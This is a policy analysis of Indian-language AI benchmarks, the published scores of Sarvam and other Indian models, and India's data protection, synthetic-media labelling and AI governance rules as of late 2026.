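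Professional translators made the Indian-language versions of IndicGenBench from existing English material. Every language has the same items, so a lower score in Konkani than in Hindi can't be due to harder questions. But much of the material has nothing to do with India. The sample items include a Konkani translation of a sentence about schools in Atlanta and a Punjabi passage about the return of soldiers' bodies after the Korean War. IndicGenBench therefore meets the white paper's demand for language coverage but not its demand for cultural knowledge.

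The best model in 2024, Google's PaLM-2-L, scored 69.3 when the passage and the questions about it were in the same Indian language, and 83.7 on the English version. It was much better at reading the smaller languages than writing them. When translating from English, it scored 56.9 for the larger languages but 41.9 for the smallest, a much wider gap than the 68.2 and 62.6 it scored when translating into English. A ministry could take this as a reason to test a chatbot's replies as well as its understanding of questions, but the scores are too old to guide a purchase.

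### Bias and safety

Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *FairI Tales*, built Indic-Bias, which covers 85 identity groups: 24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regions and 19 tribes. Sociologists helped choose more than 1,800 topics, and GPT-4o wrote most of the scenarios, which people then checked. The test has about 20,000 scenarios in three tasks:

- In the plausibility task, the model reads two versions of a story that differ only in the group named, and chooses the more likely one. In one example a Hindu or a Muslim man picks a tourist's pocket in a market.
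- In the judgment task, one story involves two people, and the model has to decide which of them did something good or bad. It might have to guess whether a Gond or a Marathi student won a scholarship, when nothing in the story favours either.
- In the generation task, the model writes at length, for example advising a Telugu employee who keeps arriving late. A second model then compares the advice with what someone from another group received.

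The team ranked the groups with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each choice counts as a game, and a group's rating rises when the model picks it. A gap of 100 points means the model would pick the higher-rated group about 64 per cent of the time. If a group has a much higher rating for bad deeds than for good ones, the model is biased against it.

These tests produce the kind of number the white paper calls for, because a regulator could set a maximum gap. Most of the 14 models tested associated marginalised groups such as Dalits with bad deeds more than with good ones, and some repeated common stereotypes in over 70 per cent of the relevant writing tasks. Asking a model to explain its choice did not reliably help. The test's weakness is that it asks models to guess who did something, such as picking a pocket, and few government services use models that way. The writing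 task is closer to real use, but another model judges the responses and may share the same biases.

MeitY's Inspect India Evals adds a safety test that is closer to a government department's work. A model should refuse to explain how to fool the Aadhaar identity system but should answer questions about how to enrol in it. The test counts both harmful answers and needless refusals as mistakes, which is sensible because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

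The published results are much less useful than the design. MeitY ran only five questions per test on each of five models. Llama 3.1 8B, an American model, scored 0 per cent in English and 60 per cent in Gujarati on the knowledge test, a gap that is surely due to chance. Sarvam-M came first on Indian culture with 60 per cent, but MeitY found a statistically significant difference between the best and worst models only on the safety of public digital services. Even that is weak evidence, because MeitY made several comparisons without correcting for the chance that one would look significant by luck. The abstract gives Sarvam-M and Gemma 2 27B 80 per cent each on MeitY's fairness index, while the results table gives them 76.6 and 83.1. MeitY describes the run as a pilot and recommends at least 50 questions per task.

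### Accents, noise and spelling

Speech tests usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100 per cent if a system adds many words.

*Svarah* (Javed, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tests speech recognition on English spoken with Indian accents, using 9.6 hours of recordings from 117 people with 19 native languages. Some speakers read out requests such as "Add 2kg Tomato, 1 Cadbury Chocolate to my shopping cart". The best system, OpenAI's Whisper, had an error rate of 7.2 per cent, against 2.7 per cent on LibriSpeech, a standard set of recordings by native speakers. Another open system, Wav2Vec2, had an error rate of 1.8 per cent on LibriSpeech and 24.9 per cent on Svarah. A buyer who looked only at LibriSpeech would have chosen Wav2Vec2 over Whisper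 and got more than three times as many errors on Indian-accented English. This is about the best available evidence for the white paper's argument that India needs its own tests.

Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, assembled a much broader test, with about 100 hours of speech in all 22 scheduled languages. Around 43 hours are recordings of 5,099 people in 356 districts, and the rest is difficult audio from internet videos. Their scoring accepts more than one spelling of a word. Hindi writers may spell "hospital" as हॉस्पिटल or हॉस्पीटल, and an ordinary test would count one of them as an error.

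Indian systems did best. AI4Bharat's IndicConformer and Sarvam's Saaras had average error rates of roughly 10 to 15 per cent on the field recordings and 27 to 34 per cent on the videos. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe were 35.8 and 89.0 per cent. On the Manipuri field recordings, IndicConformer had an error rate of 10.6 per cent, compared with 51.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's error rate was also over five points higher for people with no schooling, a group that would include those most likely to need a voice service, than for graduates. The other leading systems showed little difference between the two groups.

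The result should be discounted somewhat because most of the team works at AI4Bharat, which built the winning system, IndicConformer, and two of the six authors work at Sarvam. IndicConformer may have had an advantage on the field recordings because they follow the same method as AI4Bharat's earlier speech collection. But it also led on the internet videos, and the gaps are too large for favorable test conditions alone to explain.

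Even the best system isn't ready for every district. IndicConformer's error rate was 4.6 per cent in Bharuch in Gujarat and 54.9 per cent in Koppal in northern Karnataka. Saaras got more than 80 per cent of words wrong when a telephone was ringing in the background, a serious fault in a system for call centres. A state government should test systems with recordings from its own districts.

### Two pictures of Sarvam 105B

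Sarvam AI has published far more scores than any other Indian team. It says its 105B model matches or beats most models of its class, which is hard to reconcile with the low score the model got in April 2026 from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The table compares the model with gpt-oss-120B. The first five rows are Sarvam's figures, and the last is from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | What it measures | Sarvam 105B | gpt-oss-120B |
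|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| Tau2 | Customer service with software tools | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| Intelligence Index, April 2026 | A mixture of hard tests | 18 | 33 |

The two sources disagree less than they seem to. Sarvam's announcement gives both models' scores on 13 tests, and gpt-oss-120B leads on eight. Several of the tests are also too easy to separate good models. When two models get 97 and 98.6 per cent of mathematics problems right, the test can't show which would do better on harder ones.

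Artificial Analysis used harder tests, some of which exposed weaknesses that Sarvam's choice of tests did not. On TerminalBench Hard, where a model must complete difficult jobs by typing commands into a computer, Sarvam 105B succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.5 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of the same size. Sarvam 105B did better on some other agent tasks, and its overall agent score of 25 was higher than GLM-4.5-Air's 21. The smaller Sarvam 30B scored 12 on the Intelligence Index, against 22 for a Qwen3 model of similar size and 30 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

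Artificial Analysis also says that Sarvam's rivals use more parameters on each token, which would partly explain the gap. But gpt-oss-120B uses about 5 billion, half as many as Sarvam 105B.

The worst results were on the Omniscience index, a test of factual knowledge. It subtracts the percentage of questions answered wrongly from the percentage answered correctly, and declining to answer doesn't change the score. Sarvam 105B scored -60 and Sarvam 30B scored -72. Since right and wrong answers can't total more than 100 per cent, the larger model got at most 20 per cent of the questions right and the smaller one at most 14 per cent. Artificial Analysis found that both models tried to answer far more questions than they should have. A department could reduce the risk of false answers by making the model answer only from supplied documents, but it shouldn't rely on either model's own knowledge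 for facts.

None of these scores describes the version now on sale. According to Sarvam AI's page *Sarvam-105B*, the company's service now runs on newer parameters, Sarvam-105B-1711, but the page still lists the scores from the original launch. Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index in October 2026, so a newer model's score can't be compared with Sarvam's 18 from April. A buyer should ask for results on the new version.

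### Sarvam's language test

The Intelligence Index doesn't cover Indian languages. Sarvam's strongest claim is that its 105B model wins 90 per cent of comparisons with other models in these languages. Sarvam designed the test behind this figure. It started with 110 English prompts, 50 on general conversation and 20 each on science, mathematics and coding. It then translated them into all 22 scheduled languages and wrote each translation in both its native script and Roman letters, for a total of 4,840 prompts.

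In each comparison, two models answered the same prompt, and Google's Gemini 3 judged the answers on fluency, correct language and script, usefulness, and length. Because a judge might struggle to check a mathematical proof in Bodo, Sarvam had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write reference answers in English. Gemini used these only to judge usefulness.

The test includes Indian languages typed in Roman letters, which most tests leave out. Sarvam also published the prompts, so others can repeat the test. The results are good evidence that Sarvam's models reply in the right language and script, in a style that Gemini rates above their rivals'.

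A win rate doesn't show how good the answers are, because one model can win a comparison even when both get a medical question wrong. The rate also depends on the opponents. Sarvam's 30B model won 87 per cent of its science, mathematics and coding comparisons, and the 105B model won 84 per cent. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at mathematics and probably faced weaker rivals.

The 4,840 prompts are also less varied than they appear, since they contain only 20 different mathematics problems. All the prompts started in English, so they test whether a model can discuss general topics in Tamil but hardly test what it knows about Tamil Nadu. Gemini may not be able to judge fluency in Santali, given how little Santali text exists. Native speakers could have checked its judgments, but Sarvam's announcement mentions no such check. The company's product page lists only the ten most-spoken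 Indian languages as supported, so an average over all 22 is not a reliable guide for a buyer who needs one of the other 12.

### Whether foreign models serve Indian languages poorly

Other researchers' tests of written language are much less favourable to Sarvam. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) compared Sarvam 30B with Google's Gemma 4 31B on factual questions in ten languages, and Gemma scored higher in all of them. In Tamil, the weakest language for both models, Gemma scored 56.9 per cent and Sarvam 33.2 per cent. An older Gemma model graded the answers, which may have biased the scores towards Gemma. Gemma also uses about 13 times as many parameters for each token, so it costs much more to run. But the result is evidence against the idea that training for Indian languages is enough to beat a good general model.

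*VakyArth* (2026) tested whether models understand what speakers mean beyond their literal words, in languages including Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Gemma 4 31B chose the right interpretation 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the much larger Sarvam 105B. Gemma was also clearly better at translation.

The widest gap was in practical office work. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tested models on turning ordinary questions into database queries, as an official might when looking up how many pensions a district paid in May. Sarvam 105B averaged 13 per cent across Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, while OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 48. Both scored higher in English, Sarvam by 7 points and GPT-5.4 Mini by 6. Sarvam's low score is mostly because it is bad at database queries in any language, since it scored only 20 per cent in English.

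The claim that foreign models serve Indian languages poorly is only partly true. They tend to do worse in Indian languages than in English, as they did in 2024. But for text in the more widely spoken languages, the best foreign models now score higher than Sarvam's on most of the independent tests. The claim is much stronger for speech, where Indian systems lead, especially in languages such as Manipuri. There is too little evidence to judge the claim for text in Santali, Bodo or Dogri, because most of these comparisons cover ten languages or fewer.

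OpenAI also released a test of Indian languages and culture in November 2025 (*Introducing IndQA*, 2025). A company that tests its models on Indian culture probably intends to improve them, so any finding that foreign models are weak there may soon be out of date.

### The claim of 80 per cent

An official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of frontier capacity, but did not name a test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026), a survey from August, can be used to check which tests would support that figure. It compares the best published Indian scores, all from Sarvam 105B, with the best from four leading foreign models.

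| Test | Sarvam 105B | Best foreign score | Sarvam's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | 91.6 | 89% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 94.1 | 84% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.2 | 64.7 | 17% |

On the first two tests, Sarvam does better than the official claimed, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, it does far worse. The last comparison is probably unfair, because the foreign model could use tools such as web search and Sarvam's table doesn't indicate that its model did. Still, the contrast shows how easily someone could get almost any percentage by choosing the right test.

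Dividing one score by another is also a poor way to measure ability. GPQA Diamond has four choices per question, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent, which this method would count as 27 per cent of frontier capacity. Comparing error rates is more practical. Sarvam 105B gets 21.3 per cent of the GPQA questions wrong and the best foreign model gets 5.9 per cent wrong, so a user would have to catch 3.6 times as many errors with Sarvam.

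The phrase "some of the domestic models" is also hard to support. Agarwal, an official at the authority that runs Aadhaar, and Jain, an intern there, surveyed the Mission's twelve teams and found that only Sarvam had published scores across several kinds of task. BharatGen had published a few scores, and Avataar had limited results for its video model, which they identify as a distilled version of Alibaba's Wan 2.2. They found none for most of the others. They point out that a missing score doesn't prove that a model is bad, since a team may have tested it without publishing the result. But these teams are spending public money, so the government could reasonably require them to test their models on a common set of unseen questions and publish the scores before they receive their next payment.

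## The rules that apply to model builders

No Indian law requires a developer to test a general-purpose AI model before releasing it. The binding rules mostly concern the data that goes into a model and the audio and visual content it generates. Jain and Thakur describe these rules in their chapter on governance, but part of their account was already out of date when it was published.

Suppose a company in Hyderabad builds a model that talks to patients in Telugu and makes short health videos. It trains the model on books, social media posts, and recordings of calls to a hospital helpline. It publishes the parameters for anyone to download and runs the model as a paid online service.

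| Step | Who has duties | Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting recordings of patients' calls | The company and the hospital | Digital Personal Data Protection Act | Main duties start in May 2027, under the November 2025 timetable |
| Collecting posts that people made public themselves | Nobody | The same Act, which exempts this data | Exempt |
| Copying books | The company | Copyright Act | In force, but its effect on training is unsettled |
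| Suffering a cyberattack | The company and its cloud provider | Directions from CERT-In, the national cyber response agency | Binding |
| Testing the model for harm | The company | India AI Governance Guidelines | Voluntary |
| Publishing the parameters | The company | None specific to models | No duty |
| Running the video service | The company | IT Rules | Binding since February 2026 |
| Posting a video on a large platform | The user and the platform | IT Rules | Binding since February 2026 |

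The 2022 CERT-In directions apply to other companies as well as cloud providers, though Jain and Thakur mention them only as a duty of cloud providers. The directions' list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI systems. If someone broke in and copied the Hyderabad company's unreleased parameters, the company would have six hours to report the attack.

### The Governance Guidelines

MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines* (Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025). Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the committee that wrote them. An earlier draft drew more than 2,500 submissions.

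The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) concluded that India did not need a separate AI law, based on the committee's assessment of the risks at the time. The guidelines favour having existing sector regulators oversee uses of AI. For example, the Reserve Bank would deal with a lender's chatbot. One of the seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", meaning that responsible innovation takes priority over caution, other things being equal.

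The committee wants liability to depend on what each party did, how much risk it could foresee and how careful it was. Suppose the Hyderabad model tells a patient to take 5 milligrams of a drug instead of 0.5. If the hospital had removed the step in which a nurse checks doses, it would bear much of the responsibility. But if the company had found in testing that the model drops decimal points in spoken Telugu and had not warned the hospital, more of the responsibility would shift to the company.

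This principle is fair, but it gives a judge no guidance on how much responsibility should shift. The guidelines also have no legal force. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (February 2026), an official explainer, acknowledged "insufficient clarity" about how to divide liability among developers, deployers and users.

The committee also asks companies to publish transparency reports on the risk of harm to people in India. These reports can include the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies can send sensitive parts to a regulator in confidence. The committee relies on reputation, peer pressure and rewards such as official certification to persuade companies to take part. It expects some voluntary measures to become compulsory later, and suggested that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule within 9 to 12 months, a period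 that ended in early November 2026.

Jain and Thakur summarise most of this accurately, but they leave out the possible liability for AI output, which could cost builders the most. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects companies from liability for content that other people send through their services. Ravindran and colleagues think this immunity does not extend to many AI systems that generate or alter content. If they are right, a company could be liable for its chatbot's answers in cases where a social network would not be liable for a user's post.

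The committee also found gaps in the older laws it wants to rely on. India bans using scans to find out the sex of a foetus, because some families abort girls. A model that analyses radiology images could reveal the sex, so the committee recommends reviewing the law. A builder might unintentionally give a general image model this ability by training it on enough medical scans.

### Personal data

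The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 regulates organisations that decide why and how to process people's data. As Jain and Thakur apply it to models, a builder must have a stated purpose for using personal data, use only what that purpose requires, and protect it with reasonable security.

The callers in the helpline recordings, for example, gave the hospital their details to book appointments. Training a speech model is a different purpose, so the company would normally need their consent. It would also have to decide what to tell them. "To train a general-purpose model" hardly limits what the company can do, because people can use such a model for almost anything. Ravindran and colleagues list how well purpose limits fit modern AI as an open question.

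It is even harder for the company to comply when a caller withdraws consent. It can delete the caller's recording, but it can't easily remove what the model learned from it. The IndiaAI Mission is funding research on how to do this, which is known as machine unlearning.

Jain and Thakur do not mention that the Act exempts personal data that people have made public themselves. The Act gives the example of a blogger who posts her personal data on social media. The Hyderabad company could train on her posts without getting her consent, stating a purpose or taking any of the Act's security measures. The exemption would not apply if a friend had posted her phone number without asking her. A program that collects millions of web pages usually can't tell these cases apart, so the company could rely on the exemption for her own posts but not for everything on the open web.

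The White Paper also omits the Act's exemption for research. It covers processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics, provided the organisation follows the required standards and does not use the data to make decisions about particular people. Unlike the copyright exception as MeitY's committee reads it, this exemption is not explicitly limited to non-commercial work. A company could argue that training a model is research, but that argument weakens once it sells the model. The Act also lets the government excuse startups from some duties, such as giving people notice, which could help most of the teams that the Mission supports.

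The white paper's most serious omission is the timetable. Jain and Thakur write about the Act's requirements in the present tense, but the main ones were not yet in force. The government notified the implementing rules in mid-November 2025, four months before the paper came out. The rules set up the Data Protection Board at once, but gave organisations 18 months, until May 2027, to prepare for duties on consent, purpose and security. Until then, an older and narrower set of rules protects sensitive data such as health records and passwords.

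The new duties begin in May 2027, so they don't cover training done in 2026. But a company that still holds the recordings then will have to comply. The maximum penalty for poor security is ₹250 crore, slightly more than Sarvam's reported bill for six months of computing.

### Labels for synthetic content

The IT Rules of 2021 set conditions for intermediaries, which are companies that carry or host other people's content. Jain and Thakur describe a "proposed amendment" that would make intermediaries label synthetic content, but the amendment was already law when the white paper came out in mid-March 2026. MeitY published the draft in October 2025 and notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, according to *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), a notice from DSCI, an industry body for data protection. Business Today (2026) reported that the rules took effect on 20 February. MeitY's *Corrigenda*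 (2026), published in the official gazette on 26 February, corrected some of the rules' references to criminal statutes.

Jain and Thakur consulted most of their web sources on 9 February, the day before the notification, which probably explains the error. But the Press Information Bureau listed the new rules among existing laws on 15 February, and Jain and Thakur were still consulting sources on 6 March.

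The final rules are narrower than the draft, which covered any computer-generated information that reasonably appeared authentic. They cover only sound, images and video that show a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for the real thing. As the law firm Freshfields notes, they do not cover AI-generated text. They also exclude routine editing and changes that improve accessibility. MeitY dropped a requirement for labels to fill at least a tenth of an image or the first tenth of a recording, and now only requires them to be prominent.

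The final rules give platforms three hours, down from 36, to take down unlawful content after a court or authority flags it, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. A platform can remove an obvious fake in that time, but it has little chance to check whether a disputed order is justified, so it will probably remove the content first.

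The final rules keep other parts of the draft that Jain and Thakur describe. A service that generates synthetic media has to label it and embed permanent hidden information, called metadata, about where the file came from. Large platforms have to ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and use technical measures to check the answers.

These duties fall on whoever runs the service. The Hyderabad company must label a video it makes for a customer on its own servers. But if the customer downloads the parameters and makes the same video at home, nobody has to label it until it reaches a platform, which then has to recognise an unmarked fake. The rules are therefore least effective for open-weight models, which the Mission encourages. They also exclude text, which is the main output of Sarvam 105B and EKA-1.

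The penalty is also much weaker for many companies that run generators than for social networks. An intermediary that breaks the rules mainly risks losing its immunity under Section 79, and on the committee's reading of the law, many of these companies never had that immunity.

### The comparisons with Europe and China

Jain and Thakur compare India's rules with those of the European Union and China. Their comparison is mostly correct, but it leaves out several differences that matter to model builders.

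| Question | India | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must AI-generated text carry a mark? | No | Yes, in a form that machines can read | Yes |
| Must people declare synthetic content they post? | Yes, on large platforms | Organisations must disclose deepfakes | Yes |
| Does privacy law cover posts people made public themselves? | No | Yes | Yes, but it allows reasonable use without consent |
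| Must a builder assess safety before release? | No | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion |

India's rules and China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, both require users to declare synthetic content, so these declarations are not the "unique procedural layer" that Jain and Thakur call them. The Chinese measures also distinguish between levels of evidence. A platform labels a file as synthetic if it finds a hidden mark, as possibly synthetic if only the user says so, and as suspected if it finds other traces. Jain and Thakur describe only a single duty to add a label regardless of what the user claims.

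India's White Paper on Indigenous Foundation Models overstates the role of consent in China's privacy law. Article 13, which it cites, allows builders to make reasonable use of information that people have disclosed themselves, without their consent. In the EU, a builder needs a legal basis to use even public posts, though it doesn't have to be consent. India is the most permissive of the three because its data protection Act does not apply to such posts.

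Jain and Thakur correctly explain that the EU's AI Act requires builders of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and share information with companies that build on them. They add that open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The exemption covers these documentation duties, but builders of open models must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If Sarvam offered its 105B model in Europe, it would have to publish this summary, which no Indian law requires.

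The white paper's biggest omission about Europe is the set of safety duties that the AI Act places on builders of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The builder must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not anyone else has deployed the model. They have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Jain and Thakur mention systemic risk only as the exception to the open-source exemption.

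### Safety testing and the Safety Institute

The white paper contains nothing about testing for dangerous capabilities. In such a test, specialists might ask a model to find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it, or measure whether its advice brings a novice closer to making a biological weapon than a web search would. Jain and Thakur come closest when they mention red-teaming in transparency reports and SangrahaTox, a test of bias, stereotypes and safety for models that handle images.

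They don't mention the IndiaAI Safety Institute either, which is a strange omission for their office. Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, wrote the preface to the Governance Guidelines and gave the institute the job of technical validation and safety research. The guidelines also propose that the Adviser chair a new AI Governance Group, which the institute would support. The office's website hosts IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the January article that announced the institute.

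IndiaAI's call for partners describes the institute as a network in which each partner sets up an institute "cell" and does the work the centre assigns. This is cheaper than hiring new staff and lets the government use expertise that universities already have. It is less suited to urgent work, such as testing a powerful model in the two weeks before its release. Some of India's best AI laboratories also build models, so the centre would have to avoid asking researchers to judge their colleagues' work.

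The clearest results so far come from the Mission's safety pillar, which funds research on safe and trusted AI. In October 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced that a committee had chosen five projects from more than 400 proposals in a second round of funding. Tech Observer described them:

- Saakshya, from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, uses several AI agents to detect deepfakes.
- AI Vishleshak, from IIT Mandi and the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh, detects deepfakes and forged signatures.
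- IIT Kharagpur is building a detector for fake voices that works in real time.
- Digital Futures Lab and Karya are studying gender bias in farming data.
- Anvil, from Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad, attacks generative AI systems to find security weaknesses.

Three of the five are about detecting fakes, which is understandable in a country where a fake video can reach millions of people before anyone corrects it. Only Anvil tests generative models directly, and it checks whether an attacker can break into or manipulate a system. A model could resist every such attack and still give dangerous help to an ordinary user. MeitY's own Inspect India Evals tests for harmful answers, but so far only in a very small pilot.

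Officials have not been consistent about whether the institute exists. In the guidelines, MeitY's secretary, S Krishnan, wrote that the Mission had already set it up. Three months later, the Press Information Bureau listed it among the institutions the guidelines recommend establishing. On 1 October 2026, 20 months after the announcement, Hindustan Times' opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) was still calling for one. Six days later, the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, called for wider consultation on AI safety rules, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). In the same article, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks. India has dozens of language benchmarks, so he probably meant safety benchmarks.

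The released models come with little safety documentation. Sarvam has described its safety training, but the description doesn't show how often the finished model gives harmful answers, and the scores it emphasised at launch measure abilities. Soket released EKA-1's parameters before its safety results. Releasing the results first would have been safer, because Soket can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. GenLoop's planned Kavach model, which would filter harmful content, could help other teams, but GenLoop has not released it.

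The danger from these models is probably small for now. Sarvam 105B failed almost every task in Artificial Analysis's hard test of computer use, so it is unlikely to be much help to a skilled hacker. But Soket is aiming EKA-1 at cybersecurity and defence, where customers want abilities that an attacker could misuse.

### Whether guidance is enough

The case for relying on existing laws is strongest for small companies. A rule that required a company as small as Soket to hire a compliance department could slow its research without making anyone safer. Existing laws cover many of the harms people worry about, such as impersonating someone with a deepfake. The committee also argues that voluntary measures will produce evidence for better rules later. Mandal and colleagues reported that Krishnan argued at the launch of the guidelines for using existing laws rather than passing new ones.

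The argument about evidence depends on companies providing it voluntarily. The committee wants a national database of AI incidents, with protection from penalties for those who report them, but the government would first have to build it. If few companies report incidents or publish test results, the government will have little evidence for new rules and could mistake the lack of reports for a sign that AI systems are safe.

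Copyright law and the CERT-In directions already apply to the builders of base models, and the main data protection duties will follow in 2027, so the critics' objection that builders have no binding duties is not literally true. But none of these rules concerns how a model behaves. A company that only publishes a model's parameters has no specific duty to test them, document their weaknesses or warn the hospitals that use them. Jain and Thakur themselves write that accountability "cannot be limited to the downstream application developer", but they do not explain how a builder that refused to cooperate could be held responsible under voluntary guidance.

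A binding rule need not burden India's young companies. If India adopted the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations, the final training run of Sarvam 105B would use only about 7 per cent of that, and a trillion-parameter model of Kimi K2's design could also stay well below it. The rule would therefore apply mainly to the largest foreign models that Indians use. But training compute is only a rough guide to danger, and newer models can do more with less of it.

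Without a new law, the government could require safety results for the models it supports before a team publishes the parameters. The computing would be cheap, since one per cent of the processor time in EKA-1's final run would cost about ₹7 lakh at the subsidised price. It would be harder to find people who can design the tests and interpret the results, but a properly staffed Safety Institute could do both for every team.

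The government has moved towards legislation since the white paper came out. On 8 October 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its main subject, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He added that industry "has to take the primary responsibility". On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). This reversed the committee's conclusion less than a year after MeitY published it. Earlier that month, industry experts had called for a mix of voluntary and binding measures, according to Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026).

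The consultation paper missed its deadline. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, Hindustan Times, 6 December 2026). Advanced models will keep developing while officials write, so the ministry may do better to publish a short paper on builders' duties now and revise it later.
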